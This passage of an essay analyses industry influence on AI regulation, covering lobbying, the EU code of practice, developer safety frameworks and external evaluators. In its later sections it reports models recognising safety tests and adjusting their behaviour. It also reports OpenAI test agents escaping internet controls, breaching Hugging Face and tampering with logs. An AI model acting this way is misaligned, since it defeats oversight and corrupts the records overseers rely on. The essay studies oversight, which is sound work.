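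However, the Norwegian system was voluntary, and the industry's trade association ran much of it. Some companies did not let their managers take part, and others delayed deciding how much they would publish. Members did not have to investigate the underlying cause of a leak or respond to another company's warning. Sabel and colleagues think the regulator could have made both compulsory under existing law, but it preferred to monitor the main operators one at a time.

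Improvement can also fade if companies have to examine their problems but don't have to act on them. Massachusetts and 13 other American states required companies to plan how to reduce pollution. Lori Bennear found that these laws lowered toxic releases by about 30 per cent, but Sabel and colleagues note that the effect lasted only six years.

Incident reporting could help with a shared blind spot such as the residue in the relief valves. A fitter could report that a valve had jammed without first proving that residue caused drift. But the reporting form would have to accept unexplained failures, and someone would have to compare reports from different plants. Incident reporting is also slow because something has to go wrong first, and it works best when small failures give warning of large ones. The flood at the Blayais plant in 1999 gave the nuclear industry such a warning, but in 2011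 most of Fukushima Daiichi's emergency generators were still in basements.

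## What studies find about industry influence on AI rules

Governments have only recently begun to write binding rules for general-purpose AI, meaning models, such as those behind ChatGPT, that can do many kinds of tasks. Researchers therefore have few inspections or enforcement decisions to study. Instead, they have interviewed experts, coded news articles and counted citations in public comments, and campaigners have collected lobbying documents. This work reveals a fair amount about how AI companies try to influence policy, but much less about whether the public lost anything as a result.

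### What policy experts told interviewers

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews that the lead researcher held with AI policy experts in January and February 2024. Most worked at American universities, research organisations, think tanks or advocacy groups. Two were current or former congressional staffers, and four interviews were with European experts. The researcher showed them a table of ways industry can influence policy, invited them to add others, and asked which mattered most for AI.

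Agenda-setting, steering officials towards some problems and away from others, came up as important in 15 of the 17 interviews. Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings, came up in 13. Academic capture, in which companies fund or promote researchers who may then influence officials, came up in 10, and information management, the selective release of what a company knows, came up in nine. Information overload, the problem Wagner described in pollution rules, came up in only one.

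The examples of agenda-setting resemble what the power-knowledge account describes. One expert complained that companies prefer to argue about technical details, and compared this to debating the military using the military's own statistics. The military has more figures and can always produce others, so its critics feel they are losing. Another expert objected that companies treat demographic variety in generated text and images as the main measure of AI ethics. If regulators adopted that measure, someone worried about an AI system's effect on jobs would be in the same position as the fitter with his residue.

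These are perceptions, and the researchers contacted nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time. The table may also have prompted people to mention mechanisms they would not have thought of on their own. The number of interviews that mention a mechanism doesn't measure its strength, since one mentioned by 15 people could be weaker than one mentioned by four. Most of the experts did not think that industry had captured American AI policy, though many were concerned about industry's level of influence. They mostly feared that capture would produce weak rules or none. None suggested that officials identified with the AI industry in the way Kwak described among bank regulators, but seven worried that officials deferred to executives and technical experts because of their status.

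### Capture mechanisms in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) drew up a much longer list, with 27 mechanisms in five groups. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news reports, and the team built the list from their notes and earlier research. It then looked for these mechanisms in 100 articles. It drew 25 at random from a collection its members had made. The other 75 were Reuters reports from three periods between October 2023 and March 2025, which covered three international AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU's AI Act.

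Two researchers read each article separately and recorded the mechanisms they saw. Their choices matched exactly for 21 articles, partly overlapped for 44, and had nothing in common for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and settled on a joint list. For example, one researcher had classed a partnership between the French AI developer Mistral and a German defence company as economic coercion of the government, but the other had not, and they dropped the label. Such discussions correct mistakes, but with so little agreement at the start, another team using the same definitions might well have reached different totals.

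The joint lists contain 249 instances. The most common group was influence on knowledge and public debate. The second was what the researchers call "elusion of law", which is mostly breaking or stretching existing laws on issues like privacy, copyright and competition. About half of the articles also contained an argument that the researchers saw as justifying capture. The most frequent arguments were that regulation stifles innovation (16 articles) and that it is needless red tape (15).

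Carpenter and Moss would not count many of these instances as capture. A company that breaks copyright law is defying the authorities rather than controlling them, and an article reporting that a regulator punished the company is evidence of the regulator's independence. Some rules do stifle innovation, so an official who repeats that argument may simply believe it. Birhane and colleagues say they did not try to measure the extent of capture, but they still urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency, which their counts alone cannot justify.

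A news sample also reflects what journalists can see. Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles from the team's own collection but in only 2 of the 75 from Reuters. Private meetings seldom make the news, unlike lawsuits and summit speeches, so the low count doesn't show that lobbying is rare. The team also kept only Reuters articles whose titles contained certain words, including "OpenAI", "Musk" and "antitrust", which favours stories about companies in dispute with governments. The average number of mechanisms per article rose from about two in the first two periods to about three in early 2025. Companies may have become more aggressive, or Reuters may have had different events to cover. The study is most useful as a catalogue of tactics and arguments that other researchers could test one at a time.

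### Lobbyists and career moves

Official registers record some of the contact that journalists miss. Wei and colleagues cite a count based on American records, in which the number of lobbyists working on AI rose by 120 per cent between 2022 and 2023. Industry organisations had hired 85 per cent of these lobbyists. In 2023, 77 per cent of the AI meetings registered by senior members of the European Commission were with industry. Money has since gone into elections too. Birhane and colleagues describe a political fund that has pledged tens of millions of dollars to promote policies that suit the industry. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

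The 2023 figures predate most current AI rules, and they measure access rather than results. They may count a bank's lobbyist who raised AI once the same as one who worked on it all year for an AI developer. A register of meetings also doesn't show what anyone asked for or got. But an official who has three quarters of her meetings with one side has fewer chances to hear what that side has left out.

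Evidence on staff moving between government and industry comes mostly from individual cases. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, became an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder, and lobbied for a provision in the AI Act that would have exempted the company from some requirements. A senior aide to Chuck Schumer, then the leader of the US Senate, became a policy executive at Microsoft. Microsoft was later the only company with two representatives at the first of Schumer's forums on AI. Birhane and colleagues found ten such moves in their 100 articles, six of them in the United States. In four of the ten, the official still had a stake in a company while in office. In 2023, campaigners found that three quarters of Google's and Meta's EU lobbyists had once worked for an EU or national government body.

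Experts disagreed in early 2024 about how much the revolving door mattered for AI, and some expected it to matter more once there were rules to interpret. One compared AI with nuclear energy in the 1950s, because few credible experts were independent of the industry or would refuse a job in it after leaving government. That is plausible, but unlike the patent study, a list of job moves can't show whether officials favoured their future employers.

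Some disputes concern people moving into government. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, opened an inquiry into the Commission's appointment of an AI envoy. In *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment*, Transparency International EU says that the envoy sits on several boards and owns millions of euros' worth of shares in AI companies, and calls on the Commission to rescind the appointment. These are potential conflicts of interest, and the group does not identify any decision that these interests affected.

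### Evidence in public comments

Tran and colleagues examined written comments, which leave a record of every participant. They searched for US federal dockets (the public files on a proposed rule or a request for information) that were strongly related to AI and had led to some government response. They found 40 dockets from ten agencies, with 13,698 comments in total. Excluding duplicates, unreadable files and comments shorter than two pages left 2,664. They then used a language model to extract the sources that each comment cited.

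Companies cited fewer sources than any other kind of organisation, with about four citations in a comment of typical length. The table shows other commenters' citations as a multiple of that number, for comments of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | about 8 | no clear difference |
| Civil society organisations | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.2 |
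| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | no clear difference |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | no clear difference | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |

If companies were overwhelming agencies with technical literature, their comments should contain more of it than other people's. Tran and colleagues did not find this, so they saw little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. They also expected companies to cite their own work most often, but found no reliable difference between companies and other organisations. Just 38 of 779 commenters, including 10 companies and 13 civil society organisations, made more than half of all self-citations. If self-citation narrows what a regulator sees, a few very active organisations of several kinds are mostly responsible.

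However, Wagner worried about how much companies submit, and Tran and colleagues excluded much of that volume by comparing comments of equal length and leaving out supplementary attachments. If a company files 40 pages with 20 citations and a campaign group files five pages with five citations, the group cites twice as much per page, but the agency has to read eight times as many pages from the company.

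Citations are also a poor measure of private knowledge. A company can report tests of its own model without citing anyone, and citation counts can't detect a failed test that it doesn't disclose. The study also doesn't cover private meetings, congressional testimony or the press, where Tran and colleagues think companies have an enormous advantage. They could not test whether comments changed any rules, because many of the dockets had not led to regulation.

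The difference between companies and their trade associations may matter more than the overall ranking. Associations cited legal sources at more than three times the companies' rate and government documents at more than twice the rate. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour, in which companies speak from experience and associations make the legal case. If so, a study that counts only companies' own comments will underestimate the industry's effort. Wei and colleagues report that many companies support AI regulation in public but are much less supportive in private, and that trade associations generally lobby against it. Companies might therefore want this arrangement because it lets them keep their public position while their association opposes the rule. But associations also employ lawyers and speak for members that disagree with one another, which could explain their citations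 even if nobody planned a division of labour. Researchers would have to compare each company's comment with its association's on the same docket to tell these explanations apart.

### Who shaped the EU's code of practice

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document their models and respect copyright law. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, which are dangers that could affect society on a large scale. The Commission had a code of practice drawn up to explain how to meet these requirements. Developers may sign the code to help show that they comply, or they may show compliance in another way.

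According to Euronews (2025), the European Commission appointed 13 experts to start writing the code in September 2024, and about 1,000 participants could comment on it in plenary sessions and workshops. In every round, the model developers also had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting. The Commission explained that these developers were the "main addressees" of the code. This is a reasonable ground for consulting them, since they know best whether a proposed test is possible, but the separate workshops also gave them repeated opportunities to make their case without opponents in the room.

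Companies used their access to ask for weaker terms. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* quotes a confidential lobbying paper from early 2025 in which Meta called the second draft of the code "regulatory overreach" that threatened AI innovation in Europe. Another lobbying paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, from the German parliament's lobby register, warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules". It said that members of civil society led the working groups, so some lobbyists apparently thought the process favoured the other side. The US government also wrote to the Commission to object to the code.

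The clearest change between drafts was to the list of systemic risks that developers must always assess. Earlier drafts included large-scale discrimination, but the third draft, published in March 2025, moved it to a list of risks that developers could choose to consider. Under the final code, published in July, developers should again consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but the compulsory list kept only four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation.

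Critics inferred that the companies' access had produced these changes. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded from interviews and lobbying papers that technology companies had "structural advantages" and had weakened the rules. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that, near the end of the drafting, the Commission gave a few leading American companies private meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. The two campaign groups also complained to the Ombudsman that the consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

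In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Brando Benifei, who had led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, says that model providers "obtained important concessions" but that parliamentarians secured provisions on fundamental rights and copyright. By the end of July 2025, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Mistral and Anthropic had committed to signing the code, while Meta had refused.

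Because the code was voluntary, companies probably had influence over it even without special meetings. The code would have been of little use if no frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) signed it, so the drafters had to consider what most of these developers would accept. The American Petroleum Institute's drafting committees faced a similar constraint, but the pressure on the code's drafters was weaker because a developer that refused to sign still had to obey the Act.

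The same question arises over the technical standards that European standards bodies are writing for the AI Act. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Setting the rules of their own game* (2025) reports that only 9 per cent of the committee's members come from civil society. The Ombudsman asked the Commission how it monitors this work (Anjinho, 2025). In April 2026 she requested a meeting to discuss whether the Commission can legally require the standards bodies to be more open (Anjinho, 2026). Outsiders who cannot see the drafts cannot tell whether a change is a technical correction or a concession.

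### Influence and harm

The AI evidence is strongest on the industry's intent, one of the things that Carpenter and Moss's tests require. Meta's lobbying paper shows that a company knowingly tried to weaken the code, and the drafts show that the code became weaker on discrimination. It is harder to show that the lobbying caused the change, because the US government was also pressing for changes and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, has called for less regulation in general. An official who removed an item from the list might have been following her superiors or agreed that nobody yet knew how to assess it.

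The public interest is harder to define. Wei and colleagues asked their experts what AI regulation should achieve, and the answers included 14 different goals, among them innovation, competitiveness, legal certainty and preventing harm. Someone who fears biological weapons above all may think that a shorter compulsory list helps developers concentrate on the worst dangers, but people worried that AI systems will treat millions of job applicants unfairly will see the same edit as a serious loss. Both can say that their preferred list serves the public.

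Campaigners have sometimes avoided this difficulty by comparing policy with what the industry wanted. LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll back of digital rights* compares the Commission's proposals for the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU rules on data and AI, with the lobbying positions of large technology companies. Close matches are a good reason to ask for the minutes of meetings. But Noll's warning about searches for winners applies here too, and the Commission had its own reasons to simplify the rules.

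The standard is clearer in a dispute about energy use, because the legislature has already set it. The AI Act requires developers to keep up-to-date information on the energy their models consume, including during development. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act’s energy disclosure application*, reports that Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, argues that the code unlawfully excuses developers when the data are missing. The Commission replied that its role was only to decide whether the code as a whole was adequate, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026.

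If Lagodinsky is right, the code falls short of what elected lawmakers decided. That would be strong evidence of a shift away from the public interest, but it would not show that the industry caused it. A developer that rents computing power may not know how much electricity it used, and the drafters may have added the exception for that reason without any company asking for it. The Ombudsman is examining how the Commission handled the complaint. To find out who wanted the exception, an investigator would need the comments and meeting notes from the drafting rounds.

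## Whether the analysis carries over to AI risk regulation

Research on nuclear plants, aircraft and offshore wells identified several ways an industry can influence its safety regulators. Most of them are easy to recognise in AI, where developers hold most of the information, wrote many of the danger categories and rate their own products. But some AI systems can also recognise a test and behave differently during it, which is a problem reactor inspectors never had.

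### What only the developer can see

A frontier developer has its models, test results and logs of what the models did, and it decides when outsiders first see a model. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) studies internal deployment, in which a company uses a model for its own work, such as writing software or designing the next model. An internal model often has more access to the company's computers than a public one, and fewer safeguards because its users are employees. Customers, researchers and journalists find many of the faults in a released model, but outsiders learn of a fault in an internal model only when the company or one of its employees reports it.

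Kwon and Casper compared two American state laws, a federal bill and the EU's rules as of January 2026, and found gaps in all of them. California's SB 53 requires developers to send confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use and to report incidents within 15 days. It does not require them to submit the test data behind the summaries, or provide for independent checks of the summaries. New York's RAISE Act requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours and to register, so officials at least know which companies to ask. The federal bill would let officials demand a model's code and its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. But officials would first have to know which company to investigate, and they would have no sign that a purely internal model exists.

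Under the EU's code of practice, a developer must reassess a powerful model when its capabilities change materially, but the developer decides which changes are material. The FAA's oversight of the 737 MAX had a similar weakness, because the agency learned what was new in the aircraft mainly from Boeing's plans.

Kwon and Casper contrast these rules with American nuclear regulation, under which inspectors work at the plant. Stationing inspectors at an AI company would close part of the gap, but the inspectors would still need to know which signs of trouble to look for. Inspectors at the Davis-Besse reactor did not know this.

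### Danger levels that companies wrote

A nuclear regulator has the final say over a plant's design basis, but AI developers wrote the nearest equivalent themselves. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each published a framework that names dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and sets thresholds for them. Each company promises to apply certain safeguards if a model reaches a threshold. Laws and codes now build on these documents. SB 53 requires developers to review their own frameworks every year, and the main document that the EU code requires for internal models is a similar framework.

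A regulator who checks whether a company has followed its framework can catch a broken promise, but will miss a danger that the framework leaves out. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) cites a finding by METR, a third-party evaluator of AI models, that the frameworks share no common threshold for a dangerous capability. Foucault's thesis about power and knowledge would apply here even if every developer were sincere, because the companies' categories determine what officials ask about. In the developers' defence, governments had little expertise of their own, and a published threshold gives outsiders a standard to hold a company to, which EDF's critics in the 1970s lacked.

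The companies also decide when a model has reached a threshold. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach Critical, the top level for cyber capability in its own framework. Boeing had given MCAS a hazard rating that made approval easier, whereas OpenAI chose a rating that called for more precautions. In the cheap-talk model, a report of high hazard is more informative than a report of low hazard. But a Critical rating may hurt a developer less than it seems to, because it also advertises how powerful the model is. OpenAI also judged for itself whether its precautions were sufficient, and on 3 September it began releasing the model to selected customers.

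### Audits, certificates and safety cases

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and nobody can enforce it in court. An outside auditor could still find things a company has missed or hidden, but the Gujarat experiment suggests that this depends on who chooses the auditor, who pays, and whether anyone repeats the measurements.

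Some proposals would give private checks a legal role. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government authorise several private bodies to certify developers that volunteer. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball thinks a central regulator would adapt too slowly and that competing bodies could try different methods. SB 813, a California bill introduced in 2025, follows a similar plan. Another California bill from that year, AB 1405, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state.

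Under Ball's plan, developers would choose among certifiers, so a strict certifier could lose clients. The certifiers of Grenfell Tower's cladding and insulation faced the same risk. Ball's safeguards against a race to the bottom include government oversight of the certifiers. But officials would need considerable expertise to notice a lax certifier, and one reason for using certifiers is that officials lack that expertise. Liability gives a company a reason to act on what it knows. The plan's legal protection would weaken that incentive, leaving the public more dependent on the certifier's judgement.

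Regulators could instead ask developers for safety cases, as Britain did with oil platforms after Piper Alpha. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes this as efficient because developers usually know more than officials about which precautions are adequate. It also warns that officials who no longer have to specify precautions may rely more on the industry for information and build less expertise of their own, and that reviewing a safety case requires subjective judgement, which leaves more room for favours.

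### Where the comparison breaks down

AI has no record like the one aviation manufacturers built up through slow design changes and accident investigations. A new model may have abilities its predecessor lacked, and Ball notes that developers make small updates to some models almost every week.

AI engineers also have no settled way of showing that a product is safe. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) argues that a model's score on a safety benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, does not indicate how the model will perform once people use it. In the economic models of expert advice, the expert knows the hazard, but Ball believes that researchers do not fully understand how AI systems work or how to control them. A developer may therefore be unable to tell a regulator the truth about the hazard, even if it wants to.

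AI experts also disagree about which hazard matters most. Nuclear engineers argued about how likely a meltdown was, but they agreed that regulators should try to prevent one. In late 2023, Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* reported that companies worried mainly about a future AI that threatens human existence, while some experts wanted regulators to consider a broader range of harms. This disagreement makes it harder to apply Carpenter and Moss's first test, which concerns the public interest.

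Rost describes a further difference. He distinguishes six kinds of opacity, or reasons why an overseer cannot see what it needs to see:

| Source of the opacity | Does disclosure solve it? |
|---|---|
| A company keeps a trade secret | Yes |
| There is too much material to review | In part |
| Standards bodies turn legal ideas such as fairness into technical rules | In part |
| Nobody has a reliable way to measure the thing in question | No |
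| The system reacts to being tested | No |
| The company designs, runs and interprets its own oversight | No |

Rost illustrates the measurement problem by comparing AI evaluators with international nuclear inspectors, who can count centrifuges and detect traces of fissile material. AI evaluators can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they cannot prove that it lacks one. Rost also cites research in which models recognised safety evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy and adjusted their behaviour.

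An AI model might learn to behave better when it detects a test, without anyone at the company intending it. Capture theory is of limited help in that case, because the company has no secret to withhold and may be as misled as the regulator. Older technologies don't pose this problem in the same way. A relief valve works the same whether or not an inspector is watching. Volkswagen's diesel cars did reduce their emissions when they detected an official test, but engineers had programmed them to do so, and investigators could find the program.

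Working alone, Rost rated six oversight arrangements on six criteria drawn from political theory. He found developers' voluntary commitments strained or failing on all six criteria, and American regulation of medical AI devices strained on only one. Voluntary commitments combine the most capable systems with the weakest institutions, and Rost accepts that his sample cannot show how much of the difficulty comes from the technology and how much from the institutions. The medical regulator, which oversees more than 1,250 AI devices, can order recalls and changes. Such powers would also be useful for less well understood systems, since an official can halt a product without knowing exactly how it works.

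### Who investigated the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributed the breach mainly to an internal research model, which the company had never intended to release, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. Kwon and Casper thought regulators were least able to see this sort of model.

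Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the incident had happened during its own testing and that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee a review. OpenAI brought in advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, and asked the research organisations METR and Redwood Research to examine how the agents had behaved.

OpenAI set the terms of this outside examination. It asked the two organisations to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) confirms that OpenAI defined this period. Greenblatt was one of three investigators, who worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. They took no payment from the company, according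 to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. OpenAI could redact their report before publication. In beSpacific's copy (2026), the investigators state that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigators still published findings that reflected badly on OpenAI. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the review found about 700 agents had taken part, when people had previously believed one or two were responsible. The outside report was 91 pages and OpenAI's was 37. A blog post, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, complains that the company's report, unlike METR's, quotes almost none of the models' reasoning.

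However, the period chosen for review left out much of what an accident investigator would want to know. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports signs of trouble from before that period. To explain why OpenAI did not prevent the breach, an investigator would have to find out who saw those signs and what they did about them.

The records were also less trustworthy than a plant's maintenance log. Greenblatt reports that agents tried to tamper with logs, and according to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were fake. Safety inspectors have always had to consider that a company might falsify its records, but at OpenAI the agents under investigation may have altered the evidence before the company itself read it.

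According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR has since said that a thorough investigation would require investigators to be able to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. The US National Transportation Safety Board can legally demand such evidence after an air crash, but METR and Redwood had to rely on OpenAI's permission. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the breach in September, but the most detailed public accounts come from OpenAI and the investigators it let in. Even if those accounts are accurate, an official who has no others depends on OpenAI's choice of what to open to scrutiny.

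This differs from regulatory capture because no official body was in charge of the investigation, so OpenAI did not need to influence a regulator to control it.

### Rival claims about capture

Many critics expect developers to weaken AI rules. They point out that companies often support oversight in general but oppose particular laws. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let a US government institute test their models. Yet much of the technology industry fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed documentation and review requirements on the largest developers. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also mainly feared weak rules or none.

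Governments may also relax rules for their own reasons. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that many policymakers dismantle safeguards because they fear that China or the United States will dominate AI. This would be political direction rather than capture, although a company can encourage the fear. The two explanations are hard to tell apart when a minister and a lobbyist give the same reason for dropping a rule.

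Other critics worry that safety rules will protect large developers from competition. Metcalf (2025), in *AI safety and regulatory capture*, argues that AI safety has enormous potential for capture, in which powerful organisations use regulation to enrich themselves unjustly. The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, explains how this could happen with the theory of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported American bans on alcohol for moral reasons, and bootleggers gained because the bans removed their lawful rivals. In R Street's account, sincere safety advocates provide a moral case for rules that benefit large companies. Fierce competition gives those companies a motive to support such rules. R Street reports that quality-adjusted prices for generative AI have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023.

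Suppose a law requires an audit that costs $5 million. A developer with $10 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 per cent of it on the audit, while a start-up with $20 million would spend 25 per cent. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies, and SB 1047 covered only the largest. But Ball warns that a threshold based on today's best models will catch smaller companies as the technology improves. Large companies also fought SB 1047, which is odd if they expected it to protect them, though they may have hoped for a milder law that would still burden their rivals. Both groups of critics could be right about the same law if it required a lot of paperwork but little real safety.

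Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, make a third argument, that safety expertise itself can narrow the agenda. Companies present their tests as rigorous enough to make voluntary promises credible, but also describe the science of testing as too "nascent" for strict law. In 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of SB 1047 that this nascency "is a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI also help finance the AI Safety Fund, which supports independent researchers, and Meta gives grants to university staff who design tests. Yew and Judge argue that this work makes self-regulation look scientific and draws attention away from the companies' business incentives.

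The companies may nonetheless be right that the science is immature. *Beyond Benchmarks* reaches a similar conclusion while criticising the reliance on tests. Poor tests are a reason to distrust both promises and laws based on them, but not a reason to delay duties that need no test, such as reporting incidents or protecting whistleblowers. Yew and Judge do not claim that safety techniques fail. To show that the techniques narrowed the agenda, researchers would have to identify concerns that dropped out because of them. Britain may be such a case, since Rost notes that bias and discrimination fell outside the remit of its AI institute. But ministers set that remit, so politics may explain the omission better. Safety expertise also helped METR and Redwood uncover facts that embarrassed OpenAI.

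The fourth claim is that opponents of regulation use the charge of capture to block rules, a tactic some writers call "reverse regulatory capture". R Street, for example, cites the risk of capture to argue for private governance in place of public regulation. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, expects large technology companies to shape the rules meant to constrain them, and would mostly leave AI to existing law on matters such as fraud and injury. Neither argument is wrong merely because it suits companies that dislike regulation. A critic who dismissed every charge of capture as a trick would make it easier for companies to get rules that protect them.

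R Street's conclusion needs more evidence than it offers. Only strong capture, in Carpenter and Moss's sense, would justify abandoning public rules. R Street gives reasons to expect some industry influence, but does not show that the public would be better off without the rules. Private governance can also serve the industry. R Street cites credit-rating agencies as private bodies with good incentives, while Yew and Judge cite them as a warning, because the agencies rated the bonds of the banks that paid them. Dickinson's alternative avoids this problem, since judges do not depend on the companies for income. But lawsuits usually come after the harm, and a company may be unable to pay for a disaster.

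### Who can check a developer

Governments and developers have set up several arrangements to offset developers' greater knowledge. These differ in who pays, who grants access and who may publish.

| Evaluator | Who pays | Who grants access | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mainly the British government | The developer, voluntarily | The institute, which often keeps results private |
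| EU AI Office | The EU budget | The law, which lets the European Commission demand access | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets |
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI | Not OpenAI | OpenAI, mostly for a period it chose | The investigators, after OpenAI's redactions |

The British government founded its institute in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its staff have technical skill, and it has released its testing software for anyone to use. But Rost points out that no statute created it and that it cannot demand a model or stop a release. If a developer refuses access, nobody has to tell Parliament. Yew and Judge cite a report that, for security and intellectual-property reasons, the institute often does not disclose its results or whether companies acted on them. They also write that OpenAI and Anthropic have helped fund it. France's nuclear institute also gave the state its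 own experts, but a French regulator could turn their advice into orders.

Since August 2026, the European Commission, which includes the EU AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission doesn't need a developer's permission to use these powers, but it still needs people who know what to ask for, because an official who requests the wrong test results may get a complete and truthful answer that doesn't reveal the danger.

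In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to admitting embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators would resemble the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. METR had unusual access for an earlier study. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and review non-public evidence, but had a say in how METR used that evidence.

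An embedded evaluator could see warning signs before an accident, which METR and Redwood had no chance to do at OpenAI. But daily contact may also make evaluators sympathetic to the staff, and an evaluator who hopes to stay has a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Refusing the company's money would not remove that pressure if the company could still end the arrangement. A nuclear operator cannot remove a resident inspector for writing a critical report. Evaluators at AI companies would have similar protection if a government appointed them and companies had to disclose publicly when they removed a finding.
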